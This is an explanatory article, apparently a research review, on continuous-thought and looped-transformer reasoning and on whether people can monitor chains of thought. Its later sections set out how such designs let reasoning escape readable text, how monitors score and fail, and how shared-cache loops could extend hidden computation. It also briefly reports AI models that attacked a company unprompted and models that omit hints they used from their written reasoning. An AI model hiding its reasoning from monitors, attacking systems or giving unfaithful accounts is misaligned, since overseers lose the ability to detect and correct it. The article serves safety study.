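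Stage 1:  question | v v | step 2 | step 3 | answer
Stage 2:  question | v v v v | step 3 | answer
Stage 3:  question | v v v v v v | answer
```

A final stage removes any written steps beyond the third. The loss at each stage covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on GSM8K and two logic tests, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The logic questions chain together invented facts such as "Every zumpus is a jompus", and ProsQA has more misleading branches. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets where the comparison matters.

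| Version | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut scored 8.8 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K and 19.5 points higher on ProsQA. But a model that went through the same training stages with the written steps deleted, rather than replaced by vectors, scored 95.5% on ProsQA (last row), so nearly all the improvement there came from the training schedule. On GSM8K, however, the vectors added 12.5 points to what the schedule achieved alone.

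### CODI: distilling written reasoning

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with distillation. It trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model reads the question and a correct written solution, then predicts the answer. As the student, it sees only the question and produces six continuous thoughts before answering. Both the teacher and the student introduce the answer with "The answer is:", and an extra loss pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's in every layer. The student therefore has to use its continuous thoughts to reproduce what the written solution contributed at that point.

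Without the extra loss, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last step from the teacher's solution. That step contains the answer, so the teacher could copy it, leaving little reasoning in its hidden states for the student to learn from.

With these choices, GPT-2 nearly matched the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning, and took 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73. The written solutions in this test were only about 25 tokens of bare arithmetic. When they contained full sentences, the speed-up rose to about six times.

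### Longer reasoning

Yerram, He and Choi (2026) argue in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* that those short solutions make continuous methods look better than they are. They compared CODI with their own method, C-MTP, which averages the embeddings of each pair of tokens in the written reasoning into one vector and trains the model to predict the tokens in the next pair. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B. The first two rows use GSM8K, and the third uses harder problems from MATH, with solutions the model itself wrote.

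| Training solutions | Average written length, tokens | Written reasoning | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Full sentences | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| MATH solutions | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the better continuous method did even worse on MATH relative to written reasoning, scoring 14.5% against 52.8%. The table lists the best of CODI's three MATH scores, which it reached with ten continuous thoughts; using 20 lowered the score. MATH problems are both harder and longer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of difficulty and length, but the near-parity on GSM8K doesn't carry over to MATH.

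Even the GSM8K results may partly reflect problem structures seen in training. Yerram and colleagues found that 100 structures cover over half of the standard training set. On three-step problems whose structure was missing from training, CODI scored 27.1% and C-MTP 42.9%.

C-MTP's mistakes on MATH were typically in the arithmetic, such as a dropped sign or digit, while the surrounding words were right. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer an explanation for such fragility in methods that feed hidden states back. Choosing a token erases small errors. If the hidden state is slightly off but "7" is still the most probable token, the next step receives exactly the same "7". A hidden state fed back directly keeps its error. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a fresh error of average squared size s², then after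 M steps the expected squared error is

s² × (1 − L²ᴹ) ÷ (1 − L²)

After 20 steps, this is about 5s² for L = 0.9 but about 210s² for L = 1.1. The argument has the same form as LeCun's about compounding errors, and the outcome again depends on whether later steps shrink earlier errors. They do when L is below 1, so the total error levels off. Converting the vector to a token doesn't help once the error is large enough to turn the "7" into an "8".

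### Can one vector hold several search paths?

According to the superposition hypothesis, a vector could in principle combine several options, whereas a written step has to commit to one. Hao and colleagues proposed this after making Coconut switch to text partway through its thoughts and looking at the probabilities of the next concept. In one example, the most probable branch after the first thought had a probability of 0.33, but after the second thought, a concept on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

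Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search this way. Its task is to say which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. Take the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D, and give each node its own place in the vector, in the order A to F. Starting from A, and leaving out a rescaling, the thoughts are:

| Thoughts so far | Vector |
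|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |

At each step, attention finds the connections that start at a node already in the vector and adds the nodes they lead to. A filter then removes weak traces and evens out the weights. When asked to choose between E and F, the model compares their entries in the vector and picks E. A written chain of thought that first followed A, B and D would have to backtrack.

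The number of continuous thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. For a model with a fixed number of layers, the best known method using a written chain of thought takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. The continuous method also uses vectors about as wide as the vocabulary. Real hidden states are much narrower, so the patterns for different tokens overlap. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) finds that continuous thoughts allow more efficient parallel computation, while written tokens allow approximate counting because they can be sampled at random.

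Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. It was nearly always right, while a 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83%. The smaller model's continuous thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, even though each training solution showed only one path.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three kinds of model. The first kind had no special training. Soft Thinking feeds such a model a probability-weighted average of several token embeddings instead of the embedding of one token. This made almost no difference in QwQ-32B. Replacing a mixture with its most probable token gave hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. One reason is that the model usually gave nearly all the probability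 to one token. But even equal mixtures of random tokens collapsed towards one prediction in the last layers of Qwen2-1.5B. This didn't happen in the same network with random parameters, which suggests that next-token training causes the collapse.

The second, GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, solved 99.0% of ProsQA questions with six thoughts and 96.6% with none. Its final answer was already the leading candidate at the first thought and remained so, whereas a model with written reasoning moved through the intermediate concepts in order. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to find the answer in one pass and keep it through the remaining thoughts.

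Only the third kind, small models trained from scratch, showed signs of superposition. Their thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and some to its neighbours. The advantage disappeared as the models got deeper:

| Number of layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with thoughts, % | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Accuracy without thoughts, % | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

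Deeper networks have enough layers to use a shortcut within one pass, and here the shortcut was worse than the search it replaced. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' method translates hidden states into probabilities over tokens, so it could miss alternatives that a model stores in another form. The 96.6% score without thoughts doesn't depend on that translation and agrees with Hao and colleagues' result for training without thoughts.

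### Weak and strong supervision

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the training signal determines how much a model relies on its thoughts. Coconut and CODI supervise the thoughts weakly, through the text or hidden states that follow. SIM-CoT and CoLaR supervise each thought directly. SIM-CoT requires a decoder to recover the matching written step from the thought, while CoLaR trains the thought to match an average over a group of written tokens.

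To test whether the model relies on its reasoning vectors, Cui and colleagues added random noise to a vector just before the answer. The noise was about 100 times as long as the vector. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B with and without the noise.

| Method | Supervision | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | weak | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
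| SIM-CoT | strong | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | strong | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | – | 61.7 → 0.03 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

On GSM8K, the weakly supervised models kept about half their accuracy when their thoughts were corrupted, so they must get many answers directly from the question. On ProsQA, only CoLaR depended much on its thoughts. The written-reasoning row is a poor baseline there because ProsQA offers two options, so a score of 0.4% means that the noise stopped the model from answering properly at all.

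Cui and colleagues also tested whether this reasoning resembles breadth-first search. They had GPT-2 do its first few steps in vectors, then finish the solution in text 100 times with random sampling. After one step in vectors, the 100 attempts contained an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one step in text. A breadth-first search should keep accumulating options, but the number rose only to 20.4 before falling to 15.8 after five steps, so the model seems to drop options as it goes.

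The variety also did not make the model's most common answer more accurate. With vectors, after five steps, at least one of the 100 attempts was right on 69% of problems, but the most common answer was right on 39%. With text, both figures were 44%. Some of the variety may reflect uncertainty about an intermediate result rather than different ways of solving the problem.

They conclude that strong supervision reduces shortcuts but allows fewer alternatives. The claim about alternatives holds for GPT-2, where CoLaR produced 3.2 different answers per problem and Coconut produced 15.8. It is less clear for Llama, where CoLaR produced more different answers than CODI. They also find that Coconut forgets what it learned in the early stages of training. Mixing examples from those stages into the later ones raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to the 42.9% that Hao and colleagues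 reported for written reasoning.

### Why continuous thoughts are hard to train

People have written many worked solutions, but nobody can supply the correct vectors for one. Training on questions and answers alone is not enough. Coconut trained this way (the row "Coconut without stages") scored 14.4% on GSM8K, lower than answering with no reasoning. Zou, Xiong and Liu argue that some kind of staged training is unavoidable, because the vectors an untrained model produces are too unlike those of valid reasoning to learn from. Coconut and CODI therefore both get their training signal from written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to discover better ways of reasoning than the text contains.

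Training is also sequential. With written reasoning, teacher forcing supplies all the earlier tokens, so one forward pass covers the whole solution. But the network can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it, so Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes for n thoughts. Caching keys and values avoids repeated computation, but the passes still have to run one after another, and a chain of 3,000 thoughts would need 3,001. The gradient also has to pass back through every later thought to reach the first. C-MTP avoids this sequential process because it can compute its averages from the written solution in advance, and each of its training steps takes about half as long as CODI's.

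Reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve on written examples, raises a different problem because it needs attempts that differ from one another. A fixed network fed its own hidden states produces the same thoughts every time for a given prompt, so its attempts can differ only in the wording of the answer. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes the same objection to Soft Thinking. Plain hidden states also have no probabilities for training to raise or lower, as *SLPO* (2026) points out.

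Adding noise solves both problems. If the program draws each input z from a bell curve around the model's vector m, with standard deviation σ in each number, then

log p(z) = −|z − m|² ÷ (2σ²) + constant

Suppose m is a single number, 2.0, and two attempts draw 2.3 and 1.7. If only the first leads to a right answer, training moves m towards 2.3. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used noise in this way on mixtures of token embeddings, and could train chains of hundreds of thoughts without written solutions to imitate. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), Butt and colleagues' models had up to 8 billion parameters.

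Their best results, however, came from training with the noisy mixtures and then generating ordinary tokens. Like multi-token prediction, continuous thoughts were most useful as a training aid. A model used this way reasons in readable text but gets none of the speedup that continuous thoughts could provide.

### Attempts with larger models

Coconut and CODI were first tested on models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both on Qwen3-4B, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied continuous-thought models with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might use the vectors better, but they also have more capacity for shortcuts, which replaced the search in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' deeper networks.

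*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Its model moves between thoughts at random, and training makes shorter, more accurate chains more probable. The paper reports higher accuracy than written reasoning, and a 9.5% improvement over strong continuous methods with chains 27.2% shorter. This conflicts with the large losses Yerram and colleagues measured for CODI and C-MTP. Those two methods may have done worse because they lack randomness, and running all three on the same long MATH solutions would test that.

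## Looped transformers: repeating layers before each token

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it predicts a token. This gives the model more sequential computation without more parameters. Researchers also call the design recurrent depth.

Such a model is still a next-token predictor and can still write out a chain of thought. Only the computation before each token changes.

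### Counting the layers

A common layout has three parts. A few opening layers process the tokens, a core of layers runs r times, and a few closing layers turn the result into probabilities. With two opening layers, four core layers and two closing layers, each hidden state passes through

2 + 4r + 2

layers in sequence. With r = 4 this is 20 layers, although the model has the parameters of only 8. With r = 32 it is 132.

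Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the amount of arithmetic. Running a four-layer core four times takes as many operations as running 16 different layers. In the plain version, each repetition also computes its own keys and values, so the KV cache is as large as that of a 20-layer model. A single user may not get faster answers either, because the processor has to fetch the core's weights again for each repetition unless they fit in its small on-chip memory.

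A late layer's results can reach the early layers only through a written token, so the number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can compute without writing anything down. This limit, the model's opaque serial depth, doesn't increase as the text gets longer. Looping the layers raises the limit but keeps it finite.

Continuous thoughts, such as those in Coconut, remove the limit. A 12-layer model that produces 100 continuous thoughts goes through 101 × 12 = 1,212 layers before it writes a word, and nothing in the design forces it to stop there. A looped model has to choose a token after r repetitions. (The two ideas can meet, as in 2026 work by Fan, Svete and Lee that joins looping to latent reasoning.)

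A looped model is also much easier to train than Coconut, because all the repetitions happen within each position and teacher forcing still works.

### How far repetition can replace extra layers

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compared a k-layer block run once, the same block run L times, and an ordinary model with kL different layers. The looped model has as many parameters as the k-layer model and does as much arithmetic as the kL-layer model.

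One of their tasks was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without showing any working. Another was to follow a trail through a string of 256 letters. In the string B D A B C A, for example, the last letter is A. The previous A is followed by B, so the first hop leads to that B. The B before that one is followed by D, so the second hop leads to D. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the hardest version of each task. Guessing would score 25% on the trail.

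| Different layers in the block | 32 numbers, run once | 32 numbers, looped to 12 layers | 32 hops, run once | 32 hops, looped to 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 49.0 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 99.5 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 96.6 | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| No looping (12 or 6 different layers) | 100.0 | – | 99.6 | – |

A single layer run 12 times was nearly as good at addition as 12 different layers. Addition suits repetition because the same operation works at every stage. To add 32 numbers, for instance, a program can add them in pairs, then add the 16 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after five rounds.

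On artificial maths problems made of linked equations, a single layer scored 24.5% when run once, 52.3% when run twice, 69.9% when run four times and 73.2% when run eight times. An ordinary eight-layer model also scored 73.2%. These problems need almost no knowledge of the world, which makes them the most favourable test for looping.

Results on ordinary text were more mixed. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens, repeating blocks of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers to reach a total depth of 24. These looped models had worse perplexity and recalled facts less well than an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters. On reasoning tests they came much closer to it and sometimes did better.

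The likely reason is that a model has to store facts in its parameters, and looping adds no parameters. A block of four layers run six times has only a sixth of the layer parameters of the full 24-layer model. Looping can still help the model make better use of the facts it has stored.

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so each doubling of depth adds about the same number of points but doubles the computation. If the whole network loops, going from 16 repetitions to 32 improves accuracy about as much as going from one to two, but adds 16 times as much computation.

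Saunshi and colleagues also got some of the benefit for reasoning without looping. They trained an ordinary model with a penalty that made its layers more alike, and its perplexity did not worsen.

### Loops in place of written steps

An ordinary chain of thought is already a kind of loop, because the whole network runs again for each token it adds. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model with some blank space to work in can reproduce T steps of a chain of thought in T loops. The looped model could in principle do better, because each loop can update many positions at once instead of adding a single token.

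The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also uses one loop for each step. A model that loops four times can't use this construction to replace a chain of 3,000 tokens, so it would still need to write out most of its reasoning as tokens.

### From Huginn's 32 loops to two

Geiping and colleagues scaled the design up in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and the layout described above, with two opening layers, four in the core and two at the end. The core starts from random numbers and receives the output of the opening layers at every repetition, which keeps information about the text available throughout. Like a diffusion model, Huginn refines noise over several passes, but it does this for each token separately and isn't trained to remove noise.

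Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so the same model can run with few loops or many. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored about 49% with four loops, 65% with eight, 69% with 16 and 70% with 32. On maths problems, gains continued to higher loop counts.

Huginn needs much more computation than its small size suggests. Its looped core has about 1.5 billion parameters, and its opening and closing layers have another 1.5 billion. At 32 loops, each token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with roughly 50 billion parameters (1.5 + 32 × 1.5). With that much computation, Huginn performed about as well as OLMo 7B, an ordinary open model, though OLMo was trained on about three times as much text.

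Later models have used far fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their layers four times, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Ouro models match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. They attribute this to the models using stored facts better, not storing more of them, which agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' results. Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, loops only twice.

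Whether a model can use more loops after training than it did during training seems to depend on how it was trained. Huginn can run for 64 loops, twice its training average, but Ouro's scores fell when it ran for more than four. This matters for the dispute over OpenAI's model because critics fear that a company could increase the number of loops later.

### The report on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

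Safety researchers were alarmed because they rely on chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, and a model that does more of its reasoning before each token has less need to write it down. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

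Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was mainly concerned about a future model rather than Astra. According to Mynet's summary of TechCrunch reporting, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, he feared that developers would scale up the method until all or nearly all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, also warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of repetitions.

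Others worried about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn reports that several experts thought Astra's reasoning might be no harder to monitor, but expected competitors to copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, argued there was cause for concern even if OpenAI went no further. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed the technique too.

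OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor chains of thought. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo all co-wrote *Chain of thought monitorability* with Korbak, Balesni and others, a 2025 paper that urged developers to study how to preserve this ability.

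### Whether a loop is worse than more layers

If Pachocki's figure is right, the best defence of Astra is that looping adds depth in the same way as ordinary layers do, and nobody objected when models gained layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times:

```
1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4
```

If forming a dangerous plan takes 1,000 layers of computation, a 100-layer model has to write down intermediate results along the way, and an overseer can catch them. A 100-layer model looped ten times could form the plan without writing down these results, but so could an ordinary 1,000-layer model. Oversight therefore depends on the total number of layers run before each token, whether or not they are repeated.

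A looped model may be less capable than an unlooped model of the same depth, because its repeated layers hold less knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues' results support this for memory but only partly for reasoning, the ability that matters most for a hidden plan. The looped models sometimes did better on reasoning.

The comparison also leaves out how easily a developer can add depth. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, and making it deeper increases the compute needed for every training step. A developer could train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more, as Huginn's 64 loops show. Two models of equal depth may pose equal risks today, but a looped one might become much deeper without a new training run, though Ouro's results show that this isn't guaranteed.

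Cost also limits the number of loops. Suppose a user's budget pays for 200,000 layer runs. The model could write 2,000 tokens at 100 layers each, or 1,000 tokens at 200 layers each. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at perhaps two to four loops, not 1,000. The logarithmic gains that Saunshi and colleagues measured also suggest that very large numbers of loops would be poor value. But the best balance could shift as training methods improve, so a limit based on cost offers no lasting protection for oversight.

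### How much "a factor of two" tells outsiders

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into a number of layers. Astra's immediate predecessor was GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If Sol is among the frontier models he meant, Sol and Astra are each between half and twice as deep as GPT-4, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, though the true ratio may be much smaller.

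A modest increase in depth can also make a noticeable difference. In the trail-following task, going from three layers to six raised accuracy from 73% to nearly 100%. Astra seems far better than Sol at working without written steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon on maths problems without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the problems a model can solve by how long they take people.

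That rise can't be credited to looping alone, since Astra's training also changed in other ways. Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that better pre-training has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. He lists this as one of several reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring chains of thought, but doesn't list looping.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

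OpenAI has not denied that Astra loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible, which nearly confirms the report. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

The launch documents said more about the model's behaviour than about its architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol but doesn't mention looping. The system card's section on training describes how the model learned to reason but doesn't mention repeated layers. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that recurrent depth arrived with Astra.

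Astra therefore very likely uses loops. But OpenAI has not said how many, which layers they cover, or whether the model was trained with more loops than it uses now. Knowing whether it was would show how easily OpenAI could increase the depth.

It is less certain that looping caused the drop in monitorability. Understanding AI thinks the architecture contributed. Raschka doubts it, according to a Chinese edition of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning whatever their design. In the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable because it used fewer.

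The cause was apparently not obvious inside OpenAI either. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Korbak had worked there to find the root cause of the drop in Astra-class models. OpenAI had just dismissed the three safety researchers. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, but they deny having been The Information's source.

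In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. For looping, the most useful experiment would train two models on the same data, one looped and one with the same depth in ordinary layers, with a shallower model as a baseline. If both deep models were equally hard to monitor, depth would be the problem. If the looped model were harder to monitor, the argument that a loop is no different from extra layers would fail.

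## Whether people can read and monitor the reasoning

The dispute over looping comes from an argument about why a chain of thought is worth reading. That argument applies to any design that lets a model compute for longer without producing text, so we can also use it to compare the alternatives to next-token prediction.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

In an ordinary transformer, results move only upwards through the layers, except when the model writes a token and reads it in again. Korbak and colleagues start from this fact, and their argument has three premises:

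1. Any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text.
2. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that takes planning, probably require chains that long.
3. People can understand the text, because training on human writing teaches a model to use words much as people do.

If all three hold, an overseer who reads the text has a chance of noticing a dangerous plan. The overseer is usually a second AI system, called a monitor, that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they could do it without writing. Korbak and colleagues treat this tendency as a separate and less dependable reason to monitor, since further training could remove it.

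Only the first premise is about architecture. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the second is true, because some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. The third depends on training, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not people can follow it. Earlier research suggests that models trained this way can drift away from legible English.

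On a hard enough task, some of the model's reasoning must appear in the text, but the text may not include the part an overseer most needs to see.

### What the text leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then checked whether the models mentioned the hints they had used. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this standard is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this standard counted as faithful by other measures.

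These tests don't refute the first premise, because following a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing it down. They do show that a chain of thought that mentions no other influence on the answer is poor evidence that there was none.

Reading the text still usually helps a monitor. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The study behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

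In a recent simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, however, a monitor did worse when it could read the chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor a reason for the drop, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible written justification might also lead a monitor to pass an action it would otherwise have flagged.

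### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure what counts as "long enough" in the first premise. It treats everything the model computes as one large circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and marks the points that people can read, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't cross a readable point.

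Operations that can run in parallel add no depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first round adds four pairs, the second adds two pairs of results, and the third adds the last two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A step that multiplies 1,152 inputs by weights and adds the products therefore has a depth of 12, with one round of multiplication and 11 of addition.

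The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on size so that a giant table of ready-made answers doesn't count. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum text length |
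|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text raises the limit by only 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Making standard transformers bigger therefore raises the limit slowly.

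Theoretical results suggest that the limit matters. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs solve efficiently, such as planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. But depth only limits what a network can compute, and a trained model may use much less of that capacity.

The bounds also depend on what counts as one step. Redwood Research has published a variant that treats any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step. Its rule of thumb gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of about 2,000, less than half the figure in the table.

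Comparisons between designs need care too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, but their mixture-of-experts example had 28 layers and the dense model they compared it with had 48. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used software from Brown-Cohen's group on Gemma 4 and found that the mixture-of-experts model was deeper. The 26-billion-parameter mixture of experts had a depth of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter dense model.

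### The depth of each design

The next table gives depth as the number of passes through each model's own network. The entries for vectors and drafts depend on whether people can read those vectors and drafts.

| Design | Longest stretch between readable points |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | one pass |
| Looped transformer that repeats its whole network k times | k passes |
| Continuous thoughts, n before the answer | n + 1 passes |
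| CALM, four tokens per vector | about one pass |
| Large Concept Model, sentence vectors readable | about 40 denoising passes |
| Large Concept Model, sentence vectors unreadable | about 40 passes × number of sentences |
| Diffusion, drafts readable | one pass |
| Diffusion, drafts unreadable | all the passes for one block, or for the whole text if there are no blocks |

Continuous thoughts raise the bound on depth most. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned in 1,000 of them, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Redwood Research reports that no open-source model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's own measure, and that depth has grown little in recent years. At that rate, even doubling depth through looping would equal years of ordinary scaling.

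Recurrence doesn't always mean great depth, though. Mamba passes a hidden summary from each token to the next, but a parallel calculation that is only moderately deeper than a transformer's can produce the same result, and the definition uses the shallower calculation. An older kind of recurrent network can't be computed in parallel this way, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

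Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies to sentence vectors, though they don't discuss them. They argue that people can probably understand an intermediate result if training pushed it directly towards imitating human writing and not much towards anything else. A Large Concept Model learns to predict the vector of the next human-written sentence, which supports treating its vectors as readable. Redwood Research's stricter rule allows only tokens whose meaning comes from pre-training, which would exclude these vectors. One reason to prefer the stricter rule here is that the decoder tends to turn odd vectors into ordinary sentences. The question largely doesn't arise for CALM, because it continues from tokens.

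### When loops share a cache

Looping k times multiplies depth by k only if each loop keeps its own keys and values. The third loop on a new token then reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens, and results still move only upwards.

Developers can save memory by letting loops share storage, but this removes the bound. Suppose a model loops ten times for each token but has room to store the results of only five loops. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the results of the previous token's sixth loop. The model processes them further, and its sixth loop stores a new result for the following token to use.

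Each token can therefore extend the hidden chain by five loops. After 1,000 tokens the chain can be about 5,000 loops long, although no single token goes through more than ten. The model still has to write tokens, but its intermediate results no longer have to pass through them.

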